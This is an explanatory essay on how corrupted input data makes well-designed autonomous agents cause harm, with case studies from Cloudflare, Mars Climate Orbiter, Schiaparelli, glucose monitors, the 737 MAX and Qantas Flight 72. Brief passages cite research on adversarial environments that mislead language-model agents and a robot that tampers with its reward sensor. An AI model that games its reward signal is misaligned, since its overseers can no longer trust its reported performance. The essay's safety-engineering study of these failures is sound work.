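# Corrupted input data as a cause of harm by competent autonomous agents

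## What it means for a competent agent to fail on bad data

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in data, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include thermostats, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, programs that trade shares, and language models that run searches and edit files. All of them depend on upstream input, meaning data from sources they do not control, such as a sensor, a price feed, a document or another program. When that input is wrong, an agent can follow a sensible rule correctly and still do damage. Rewriting the rule may not help, because later input may also be wrong.

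Safety engineers, decision theorists and machine-learning researchers have all described this problem, largely in separate literatures and in different terms, but the chain of events they describe is the same.

### From the state of the world to an action

A source measures or reports some part of the true state of the world, a transmission carries the report, the agent forms an estimate from what arrives, and the estimate determines the action. Data can go wrong at the source, in transmission, or when the agent turns the message into an estimate. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, draws this chain as a control loop. A controller, human or automatic, keeps a "process model", a stored picture of the current state of whatever it controls. Feedback updates the model, and the controller consults it to choose its actions.

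For most purposes one line is enough:

action = policy(observation)

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In the simplest textbook case, the observation equals the true state of the world. When the two differ, the agent acts on the observation, but what happens next depends on the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) expresses this in the notation of reinforcement learning, the training of a program by reward. If s is the true state and ν(s) is the altered version that reaches the agent, the agent draws its action from the policy π(a | ν(s)), but the next state still depends on s. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from faulty GPS coordinates and hits a wall.

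A single faulty sensor can cause harm even when the controller follows its rule correctly. In an invented example, a greenhouse heater switches on when the only thermometer reads below 20 °C and off at 20 °C or above. With the heater on, the air warms by 2 °C an hour. At 6:00 the air is at 18 °C and the thermometer sticks at that reading, so the heater comes on. At 7:00 the air reaches 20 °C, but the thermometer still reads 18 °C, so the heater stays on, as it should at 18 °C. The air reaches 30 °C by noon and 36 °C by 15:00, which kills the seedlings because they die at 35 °C.

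*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of teaching slides on hazard analysis, describes a computer that disables a spacecraft's thrusters while the craft is still in the air, because the computer's process model is wrong about where the craft is. Thomas notes that the software "worked as designed".

### Kinds of corruption

The greenhouse can go wrong in other ways, and they differ a good deal in whether anything signals the error.

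| Kind | In the greenhouse | Does anything signal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No reading arrives at 9:00 | Yes, if the program expects one on schedule |
| Malformed | The text "ERR" arrives where the program expects a number | Usually: the program rejects it or crashes |
| Mislabelled | The outdoor thermometer's readings arrive under the greenhouse's name | No |
| Wrong unit | 25 °F, about −4 °C, arrives as "25", and the heater stays off in a frost | Only if the number is absurd in the expected unit |
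| Duplicated | The 6:00 reading arrives three times, and a rule that averages the last three readings misses the rise since | Only if readings carry a serial number |
| Stale | The 6:00 reading arrives at noon | Only if readings carry the time of measurement |
| Plausible but wrong | The thermometer sticks at 18 °C | No |

Malformed input breaks the agreed format, through a missing field, a wrong type or too many entries. A plausible wrong value has the right format but false content. Stale data were once correct but are now out of date. One kind of bad data can also become another before it reaches the agent. A program that replaces a missing reading with zero, or with the last value it received, creates a wrong or stale reading and removes the only sign of trouble. The result is a silent failure, a fault that produces no error signal anyone acts on.

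Work on sensors makes a similar distinction. *Tureis* (2026), on faults in smart-home devices, separates fail-stop faults, in which the sensor shuts down, from a larger group in which it keeps delivering incorrect data. The common faults in the larger group are outliers, spikes, heavy noise, drift and "stuck-at" readings. A stuck value can lie inside the normal operating range, as it does with the greenhouse thermometer. That fault is also hard to catch by checking the age of the data, because the sensor sends each false reading of 18 with a new timestamp.

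*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses eight fault scenarios: drift, attenuation (the signal shrinks by some factor), noise, spikes, stretched time, compressed time, a stuck sensor and missing data. Only missing data leaves an obvious gap. Papers don't always use these terms the same way. "Drift" is a constant offset in the benchmark but a slow, progressive deviation in *Tureis*. The two need different detectors, because an offset that starts suddenly leaves a jump in the record, while a slow deviation may not.

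### A test for input failure

Bad data caused a harm if the agent, following the same policy, would have acted well given the true observation. The greenhouse case is an input failure because a true reading of 20 at 7:00 would have led the agent to switch the heater off, and the seedlings would have lived.

Suppose instead that someone typed 40 when they meant 20 while setting the threshold. The seedlings would die even with perfect thermometers, so the policy is to blame. Or suppose a storm tears off the roof, the thermometer correctly reports 3 °C, and the heater runs for a week warming the open air. The data are accurate in this case too, but the designer never considered a greenhouse without a roof, so the failure comes from an unfamiliar situation.

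Deliberate deception is harder to separate from accidental corruption. If a vandal tapes an ice pack to the thermometer, the test gives the same result as for a stuck sensor. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou et al., 2026) expresses the effect of an attack on a language-model agent as A(q, τ(e)) ≠ A(q, e), meaning that the same agent A, given the same query q, responds differently once an attacker has applied a change τ to its environment e. An accident that changed e would fit the formula equally well. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026), which is about keeping small drones apart, uses a single model for "spoofing or sensor errors", with the reward depending on the drones' true positions. STPA, the hazard analysis that Leveson and Thomas teach, also treats intentional and unintentional causes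 alike. But an attacker, unlike a worn sensor, can look for the false value most likely to pass a check, so a good record against accidents is weak evidence of how an agent will handle attacks.

Applied to real accidents, the test often gives a mixed result. Leveson describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, which happened while operators were restarting a reactor. The temperature data were incomplete or wrong, there were too few sensors to detect hotspots, and the operators added heat to a reactor that was already too hot. Better data might well have stopped them. But some of the failure would have remained even with perfect temperature readings. The automatic control system, set up for normal running, did not halt the process when temperature and pressure rose to unsafe levels, and everyone involved believed that the catalyst could not react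 with the ethylbenzene used to warm the reactor.

### The dispute over "competent"

A good deal of engineering practice implies that the greenhouse rule was competent. Leveson's scheme lists accidents in which the control algorithm is incorrect separately from accidents in which the process model no longer matches reality because feedback was "incorrect, missing, or delayed". This distinction helps a repair crew locate the fault.

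The opposing view is that a rule that relies on a single thermometer to control a greenhouse is a bad rule, however well it works on accurate data. Zhan and colleagues hold that "competence cannot be decoupled from robustness", and criticize tests of language-model agents for measuring performance but not skepticism. Leveson's own account partly supports this view. She argues that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements, where the software does exactly what its developers intended but they failed to account for some state of the system. The greenhouse rule has this kind of error because it doesn't account for a stuck thermometer.

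The mathematics for this view is older than either. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out for AI researchers the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of acting when the state is hidden. It specifies the possible states, the actions, the rewards, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for every possible state, and updates it after taking action a and receiving observation o:

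new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

The policy then maps the whole belief to an action. Kaelbling and colleagues call it "naive" to map the latest observation straight to an action, which is what the greenhouse rule does. They write that an effective agent "must take into account its own degree of uncertainty".

In the worked example, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. Before it listens, both doors are equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 points on average, and listening is better. After one report, the agent is 85 per cent sure where the tiger is. Opening the other door is then worth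 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again is still better. Two agreeing reports raise its confidence to 97 per cent and the value of opening the other door to about +6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until one door has two more reports of the tiger than the other. If listening is only 65 per cent reliable, the difference has to be five.

Here the policy includes doubt, in an amount that depends on the accuracy of the listening device. But suppose the device sticks on "left". After two reports the agent computes a 97 per cent probability that the tiger is on the left, opens the right-hand door, and meets the tiger half the time, for an average reward of −45 before the penalty for listening. It made no error in the computation, but its model of the device was wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues state explicitly that the belief matches the true probabilities because the estimator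 rests on a correct model of the observations. The policy's doubt therefore covers only the errors its designer listed, at the rates the designer assumed. The designer can add "device stuck" to the list of hidden states, so that a long unbroken run of "left" becomes evidence of a fault, but other faults will remain unlisted.

### How much doubt can achieve

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies corruption in rewards, the numbers that measure how well a learning agent is doing. The agent observes r̂ = Cₛ(ṙ), where ṙ is the true reward and the corruption C can differ from state to state. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum, so a robot that maximises observed reward stays there.

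"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem as its main negative result. Regret is the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knows the real situation. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward is 1 − ṙ instead of ṙ and the corruption turns it back into the same observed number. The agent sees the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to the number of steps, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. For example, a robot cannot tell from its data whether its reward reading in the shower is false or its reading for baking cakes is.

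Everitt and colleagues then limited the corruption to at most q states, with others known to be safe. They still constructed cases in which a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward did as badly as one that took it at face value, with regret close to the maximum. The Bayesian agent could not learn which states were corrupt, so it chose the state with the highest observed reward. However, an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states, in the latter case by majority vote.

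Later guarantees also depend on limits to the corruption. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In its setting, each reward has a fixed probability, below one half, of being replaced by an adversary. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets the adversary alter the observed next state, and gives the first provable guarantee for Q-learning when both rewards and states are corrupted.

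Zhang and colleagues limited corrupted observations differently, by requiring each false observation to come from a fixed set of neighbours of the true state. Even with this limit, the policy that is optimal on true data in their three-state example gets no reward under the worst corruption, while a policy that acts at random gets some. They also proved that there may be no single policy that is best in every state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) responded by training an adversary and the agent in alternation. Zhang and colleagues derived a bound that is more useful in practice. The loss from corruption is at most a constant times the largest difference between what the policy does in the true state and what it does in a permitted false one. A policy that changes little when its input changes slightly therefore loses little to small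 errors. This doesn't protect it from large errors, such as a thermometer showing 18 in a greenhouse at 36. Everitt and colleagues had considered assuming that reward errors are small, but dropped the idea because all their examples violated it.

It is fair to expect a good policy to doubt its inputs when the agent has some way to check them, such as a second source, a model of how its instruments fail, or a record of its own actions. The greenhouse controller could have kept such a record. By 8:00 the heater had run for two hours and the reading had not moved, so a rule that ignored this was poor by the standard of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent that receives one plausible wrong value and has nothing to compare it with can only be more cautious about every value. Whether that helps depends on how much harm comes from rejecting good values and from accepting bad ones. It seems best to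 call a policy competent if it acts well on true data, and to ask separately whether the agent had reason to doubt what it received.

Competence can also be a matter of degree. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) takes a finished policy and a minimum acceptable performance, and computes how far the real observation probabilities can depart from the designer's model before the policy falls below that minimum. Worst-case performance never improves as the permitted departure grows, so Kraske and colleagues can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval, and they have done so for problems with tens of thousands of states. They analyze departures that stay fixed for the whole run separately from those that can change with the agent's history. They note that designers often compute a policy as if the state were fully visible,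 or from an approximate sensor model, as with the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Two policies with equal scores on clean data can have very different limits.

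## Checking one message: format, range and age

An agent with only one data source can still check each message before acting on it. The simplest checks need only the message, a clock, a record of the last accepted message and a few fixed rules.

A schema is an agreed specification of the fields a message must have, the type of each field (number, text, time), how many entries a list may hold, and the unit of each number. A range check compares a value with a minimum and a maximum, and a rate check limits how fast the value may change. Both are plausibility checks, which test whether a value could be true. An age check compares the time a value was measured with the current time. A heartbeat is a message that the source sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has changed, so a missing heartbeat suggests a fault. Engineers usually write these rules by hand, though some data pipelines derive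 them from past data.

### A rule for one thermometer

Suppose the greenhouse thermometer sends a message every ten minutes. The controller accepts a message only if it meets all seven conditions:

1. It has exactly five fields: sensor, value, unit, time of measurement and serial number.
2. The value is a number.
3. The sensor is "inside" and the unit is "C".
4. The value lies between −20 and 50.
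5. The value differs from the last accepted one by at most 1 °C for every ten minutes between the two measurements.
6. The time of measurement is no more than five minutes ago and not in the future.
7. The serial number is higher than the last accepted one.

If 25 minutes pass without an accepted message, the controller sounds an alarm. At 9:00 the last accepted message is number 54, which gave 19.0 °C at 8:50. The air is now 19.2 °C. Four possible messages show what the rule can do.

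| Message arriving at 9:00 | Value | Measured at | Serial number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 19.2 | 9:00 | 55 | Accepted |
| Malformed | "ERR" | 9:00 | 55 | Rejected by condition 2 |
| Stale | 18.0 | 6:00 | 37 | Rejected by conditions 6 and 7 |
| Plausible but wrong (thermometer stuck since 8:50) | 19.0 | 9:00 | 55 | Accepted |

Every later message from the stuck thermometer also passes, while the greenhouse overheats as before. An eighth condition could reject any reading that has not changed for an hour. This would catch the fault, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever the greenhouse temperature really was steady.

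Choosing the range limits involves a similar trade-off. A range of −20 to 50 °C accepts almost any reading. A range of 10 to 35 °C would catch more errors, but it would also reject a true reading of 36 °C, when the seedlings are dying and the controller most needs an accurate temperature. The rate check can also reject true readings. If someone leaves the door open in January and the air cools by 8 °C in ten minutes, condition 5 rejects every reading until 80 minutes have passed since the last accepted one. The alarm sounds during that time, but the controller has no current temperature. Flight computers sometimes keep using the last good value during such a gap, which is safe only if the gap is short.

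### Malformed files from inside the company

On 18 November 2025, a file with too many entries disrupted most of the traffic through Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects other organizations' websites. Cloudflare (2025) described the sequence of events in detail in a post-mortem published the same day.

Every request to a customer's site passes through a Cloudflare program called a proxy. Part of the proxy uses a machine-learning model to give the request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it. Customers can block requests based on this score. The model depends on a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare then sent it to all its machines.

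At 11:05 UTC engineers began to roll out a change in the database's permissions, which let users see the descriptions of an underlying set of tables as well as the usual ones. The query behind the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying which database it meant. It now returned columns from both, and the feature file filled with duplicates. The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, and the new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare writes only that the number of rows more than doubled, which doesn't by itself explain so large a rise.)

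The newer version of the proxy checked the count and returned an error. But no code handled the error, so the program crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages from 11:28. The same malformed file did not crash the older version, which still served some customers, but caused it to give every request a bot score of zero. Sites with rules against bots blocked large numbers of legitimate requests because their rules treated the zero as a real score.

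Diagnosis took a long time because the permissions change was reaching the database gradually. The query produced a good file on parts of the database without the change and a bad file on the rest, so the network might recover or fail again every five minutes. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely. At 14:24 the engineers stopped generating new feature files, by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier good one, and by 17:06 all services were working. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019 and promised to treat configuration files it generates itself as warily as input from users.

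An update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024 after a similar mismatch in numbers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update required a comparison with a 21st input value, but the program on each computer supplied only 20, did not check the length of the list, and read past its end. A validator had passed the update because it also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. Earlier updates had done no harm because they accepted any value in the 21st field.

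Both companies' software failed on data from their own organization, but the failures needed different repairs. Cloudflare's newer proxy counted the entries but had no fallback for a bad count, while CrowdStrike's program did not count them at all. The CrowdStrike validator shows that a schema protects a program only if it describes what that program actually handles.

### The right format and the wrong unit

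Repairing a format error can make matters worse if it lets a wrong number through. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, launched in December 1998, used flywheels to control its orientation and fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, so a program on the ground calculated the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) established that the program wrote the push in pound-seconds, although the specification called for newton-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1, and the navigation software underestimated every push by a factor of about 4.45.

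For the first four months of the flight the navigators could not use these files, which had several format errors and incorrect data on the craft's orientation. Instead they modeled the effect of the thruster firings themselves, using firing times sent by e-mail. Correctly formatted files became available in April 1999. Within a week the navigators could see that the files understated the effect of the firings, but they could not easily tell by how much. They tracked the craft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows motion only along the line to Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The error also accumulated over more firings than planned. The craft's solar array was asymmetrical, so sunlight turned the craft more than the navigators expected, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as expected.

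The navigators planned a first pass 226 km above Mars. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. NASA considered 80 km the lowest survivable altitude. After the spacecraft was lost on 23 September, calculations with the correct unit put its actual altitude at 57 km.

Checking each message on its own might not have prevented this. A range check would have needed limits tight enough to exclude a value 4.45 times too small, and those would have been hard to set if the size of the push varied much from one firing to the next. A field naming the unit would have helped only if the program filled it with the unit it had used. For the next mission, the investigation board recommended auditing all data passed between the two organizations involved to see whether they met the specification. It also noted that the orbiter's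 own software had made the calculation in metric units and sent the results to Earth, where an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

People made the navigation decisions in this case, and they had signs of trouble for five months. They discussed the discrepancies by e-mail instead of using the formal problem-reporting procedure. Edward Stone, director of JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission, stressed in its statement *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* the failure to "recognize and correct this simple error".

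### An impossible altitude

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander was descending towards Mars under automatic control, with no human available to consult, when its computer calculated that the lander was already below the ground. In *ExoMars 2016*, the report of the official inquiry, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) traces the error to the opening of the parachute.

Schiaparelli carried a motion sensor, which measured how fast it was turning, and a radar, which measured its distance to the ground. Its software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up the measured turning rates over time. When the parachute opened, at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor correctly raised a flag to signal that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the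 maximum measurable rate, but it was actually swinging back and forth. Engineers believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when they accepted the sensor, and it lasted too long. The software's estimate of the orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, showing the lander as nearly upside down.

The radar then switched on and measured distances correctly. To get an altitude, the software combined each distance with the estimated orientation:

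altitude = distance × cos(angle from the vertical)

For a lander hanging upright 3.7 km above the ground, the angle is close to zero and the formula gives 3.7 km. With an angle of 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97, so the same distance gives an altitude of about −3.6 km.

The software checked the changes in altitude and speed implied by the radar against those implied by the motion sensor, and detected a disagreement that lasted more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only faults in the radar, and had reasoned that the lander could not land without it. After five seconds, the software therefore used the radar data anyway, still combined with the false orientation. Because the calculated altitude was below the set limit, the computer released the parachute. It then fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation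 completed*, because the formula for switching them off also used the negative altitude. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 150 meters per second.

Tolker-Nielsen lists simple checks that the software lacked. Altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot go from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. During the final descent, the downward acceleration cannot exceed gravity. The software could also have compared its altitude with the profile engineers had calculated before the flight.

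Range checks on the incoming messages would probably not have caught this error. The radar's distances were correct, and a saturated sensor's reading is by definition still within the sensor's range. The impossible negative altitude first appeared when the software combined the two, so a designer has to set limits on calculated quantities as well as on raw readings. Rejecting the negative altitude would not have been enough to land the craft, because the computer would still have needed another way to find its height. The inquiry board believed it had one, because the radar could have helped to establish which way was up, and that a landing might still have been possible. The board also judged that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, in which case nobody would have discovered the missing checks.

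### False readings in the normal range

A glucose reading can be badly wrong and still look healthy, which makes the error harder to spot than an absurd value such as a negative altitude. People with diabetes wear continuous glucose monitors, sensors that send readings to a phone, a reader or an insulin pump. In November 2025 Abbott announced that internal tests had found incorrect low readings from some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors. The fault affected about 3 million sensors, according to NHPR's *7 deaths and hundreds of injuries are linked to faulty Abbott glucose monitors* (2025).

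The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. Abbott reported these cases as associated with the fault, which does not prove that the fault caused each one.

The rule for the thermometer would be of little use here. Suppose a patient's true level is 15 millimoles per liter, which is far too high, and the sensor gives 6, which is healthy. The message has the right fields, the right unit and a fresh timestamp. If the sensor has read low since the patient first put it on, a rate check would find no sudden jump. A range check could not reject this reading without also rejecting healthy ones.

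The FDA mainly describes the danger as patients making wrong decisions themselves. Someone who sees a low number may eat more carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. The first New Zealand alert, Medsafe's *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025), described the danger the same way and did not mention pumps. But some patients use an automated insulin delivery system, whose controller is an agent because it reads the sensor and adjusts the pump itself. Pharmac's *Dexcom G6 CGM being retired* confirms that the Libre 3 Plus works with both publicly funded pumps in New Zealand.

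A later New Zealand notice, Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, does address the pumps. It warns that in people who use the Ypso pump with CamAPS control software, falsely low readings can reduce the insulin delivered and lead to very high glucose while the sensor still shows a low level. Health New Zealand had begun a national response after reports of severe harm, including intensive-care admissions for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Health services were contacting about 1,800 users because some had not received or understood the earlier warnings and faulty sensors might still be in circulation.

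Neither Pinnacle Health nor the FDA says how many of the injured were using automated delivery, so the 860 injuries cannot be counted as harm by autonomous controllers. Evidence for the mechanism comes from a different fault. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a case report on a child with an automated system, describes readings that fell when something pressed on the sensor and, in some instances, when the skin around it cooled. The system reduced or suspended insulin, and high glucose often followed. The report covers one patient and presents the missed insulin only as a possible explanation for the rise.

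Trials of these systems are more reassuring. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomized trials, found that ketoacidosis was uncommon and that the investigators attributed the cases that occurred to failures in the tubing and needle set or to patients not using the device as directed, not to the algorithm. This is good evidence about the controllers in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about what they do when a manufacturing fault makes a sensor read low for days. The FDA and the New Zealand bodies advise checking a doubtful reading against a second source, a blood glucose meter.

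### Tolerant and strict receivers

Internet engineers have long argued over what a program should do with a message that breaks the agreed format. The traditional advice is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". This is known as the robustness principle, or Postel's principle after the computer scientist Jon Postel. It goes back to an early specification of the Internet Protocol, where it follows an acknowledgement that readers might interpret the specification differently. A later version of the principle advises programs to tolerate faulty input and, if in doubt, to discard it silently.

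In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 9413, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) separate several ideas that people had grouped under the robustness principle. They agree that a program should survive other programs' defects without abandoning unrelated work and should withstand deliberate attacks. They object to quietly accepting input that the specification does not provide for, or guessing what the sender meant.

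Their main argument is that if receivers accept a common mistake, its author never learns of it, and over the years other programs come to depend on it and every newcomer has to accept it too. They give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty optional field. Developers whose clients needed to reach those servers had to learn of the defect and order the fields to avoid it, although the specification allowed any order. Strictness also reinforces itself, but with better results, because a new program that breaks the rules fails at once and its author has to repair it.

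The case for tolerance is strongest where nobody can fix the sender. Specifications always have gaps, and Thomson and Schinazi accept that a protocol in use is worth far more than a perfect one that nobody uses. They also accept that flexible formats help when ordinary people write the input, as with web pages. They limit their advice to software that someone can update promptly. A controller built into a wall, with a sensor from a company that has closed, may have to tolerate the sensor's peculiarities for as long as it runs.

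A system can be strict about what counts as an error and still respond mildly to one. Networks use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which routes are available, and they often pass on details from other networks without checking them. The original rule required a network to reset its whole connection with a neighbor after one invalid message. Many operators ignored this rule and used milder responses, such as treating only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted that practice and specified the response to each kind of error.

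Neither version of Cloudflare's proxy responded this way. The newer one detected the bad file and crashed, much as one flight plan brought down automatic processing for UK air traffic in 2023. The older one kept running with meaningless scores. A proxy that followed the BGP model would have refused the new feature file, kept using the previous one and alerted an engineer, though its bot filter would have been slightly out of date.

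## Comparing several sources of the same quantity

The stuck greenhouse thermometer passed every condition in the rule for single messages, but a second thermometer would reveal the fault. By 7:00 the stuck one still reads 18 °C and the working one reads 20 °C. If the controller allows a difference of up to 1 °C, this gap is evidence of a fault, but it doesn't show which thermometer is wrong. The controller then has to use a fallback, meaning what it does when it can't rely on an input, such as switching off the heater and sounding an alarm.

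A third thermometer lets the controller keep running. If two read 20 and one reads 18, it can ignore the 18 and use the other two to control the heater. Engineers call the extra sources redundancy and the comparison voting.

Two sources also cause more interruptions than one. If each thermometer is wrong one time in a thousand, at least one of the two is wrong about two times in a thousand. A controller that stops at every disagreement stops that often, which is acceptable only if stopping is safe.

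### One sensor out of two

Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. An automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down when the measured angle was high, but it originally read only one of the two sensors on any flight.

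On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor showed about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, comparing the two sensors' readings would have revealed the fault.

The US Federal Aviation Administration described the redesigned software in its 2020 review of the aircraft. The software reads both sensors. If their readings differ by more than a threshold, which Boeing gave as 5.5 degrees, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the pilots. MCAS can act only once each time the angle rises, and its strength is limited so that the pilots can counter it with the control column. These two limits matter when both sensors give similar wrong readings, because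 comparing them would not detect the error.

Two sensors are enough for this purpose because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The designers of the Schiaparelli lander believed it could not do without its radar.

### Taking the middle value

Suppose two working sensors give an angle of attack of 2 degrees and a faulty third sensor gives 50. The mean is 18, which is wrong by 16 degrees. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 2. If the faulty sensor gave 500 instead, the mean would rise to 168 and the median would still be 2. One faulty sensor cannot push the median outside the range of the two good readings.

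When every sensor works, the mean is slightly more accurate than the median because it averages out small random errors. If those errors follow a bell curve, the typical error of the median of three readings is about 16 per cent larger than that of the mean. This small loss of accuracy is worth accepting because the median protects against one wild reading. It does not protect against two sensors that are wrong in the same direction. If one sensor correctly reads 2 and the other two read 50, the median is 50.

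### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 ft between Singapore and Perth with 315 people on board. Its computers acted on a false value for its angle of attack, although two of its three sources for that angle worked normally throughout. *In-flight upset* (2011) sets out the findings of a three-year investigation by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

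The three sources were identical electronic units. Each calculated the aircraft's speed, altitude, angle of attack and other quantities from its own sensors and sent the results to the main flight computers. At 12:40 local time, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, among its correct ones.

Each value travelled as a string of 32 binary digits, which included a label for the quantity, the value, a status code and a parity digit for detecting transmission errors. Many of the spikes probably arose because unit 1 combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The evidence is clearest for Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. According to the ATSB, 88 per cent of the false Mach values matched the altitude at that moment, digit for digit. The match is less consistent for angle of attack, but the digits that represent an altitude of 36,864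 ft also represent an angle of attack of 50.625 degrees, and most of the 50.625-degree spikes occurred while the aircraft was at about 37,000 ft.

Checks on single messages were unlikely to stop these values. The unit's range check allowed angles from −40 to +90 degrees. It also probably ran before the mix-up, since the unit sent out two Mach values above the permitted maximum without a warning flag. The unit added the parity digit after the mix-up, so the digit was correct for the false message. The status code marked the false angles as valid. The investigators never found what triggered the fault. They considered a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but had too little evidence to decide.

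For most quantities, the flight computers used the median of the three units. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. In a sideslip, when the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote sensor 1. On a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus then replaced the algorithm. The new one worked as follows:

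1. Compare the three angles 25 times a second. If one differs from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, ignore that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. Normally, use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast it can change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 differs from the median by more than a threshold, even briefly, use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, use the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, with no limit on how far it has jumped and no new check for a brief deviation. Then return to step 2.

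Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time for which the aircraft could safely rely on a remembered angle while maneuvering, so it required a fresh value at the end. This handled a single spike, a lasting jump and a steadily growing error. It failed if a second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Simulations by Airbus reproduced the first dive with this sequence:

| Time since first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle used by the computers |
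|---|---|---|---|
| Before | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° (average) |
| About 1.6 s | Correct again | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The first spike lasted less than a second, so step 1 did not remove unit 1. Two other safeguards then made things worse. The limit on the rate of change, meant to suppress sudden jumps, kept the false angle from dropping back at once. An angle above 30 degrees would have disabled one of the two functions that pushed the nose down, but averaging 50.6 with 2.3 gave a value below 30. The median would have stayed near 2.3 degrees throughout.

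Both functions reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall, and together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 ft. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

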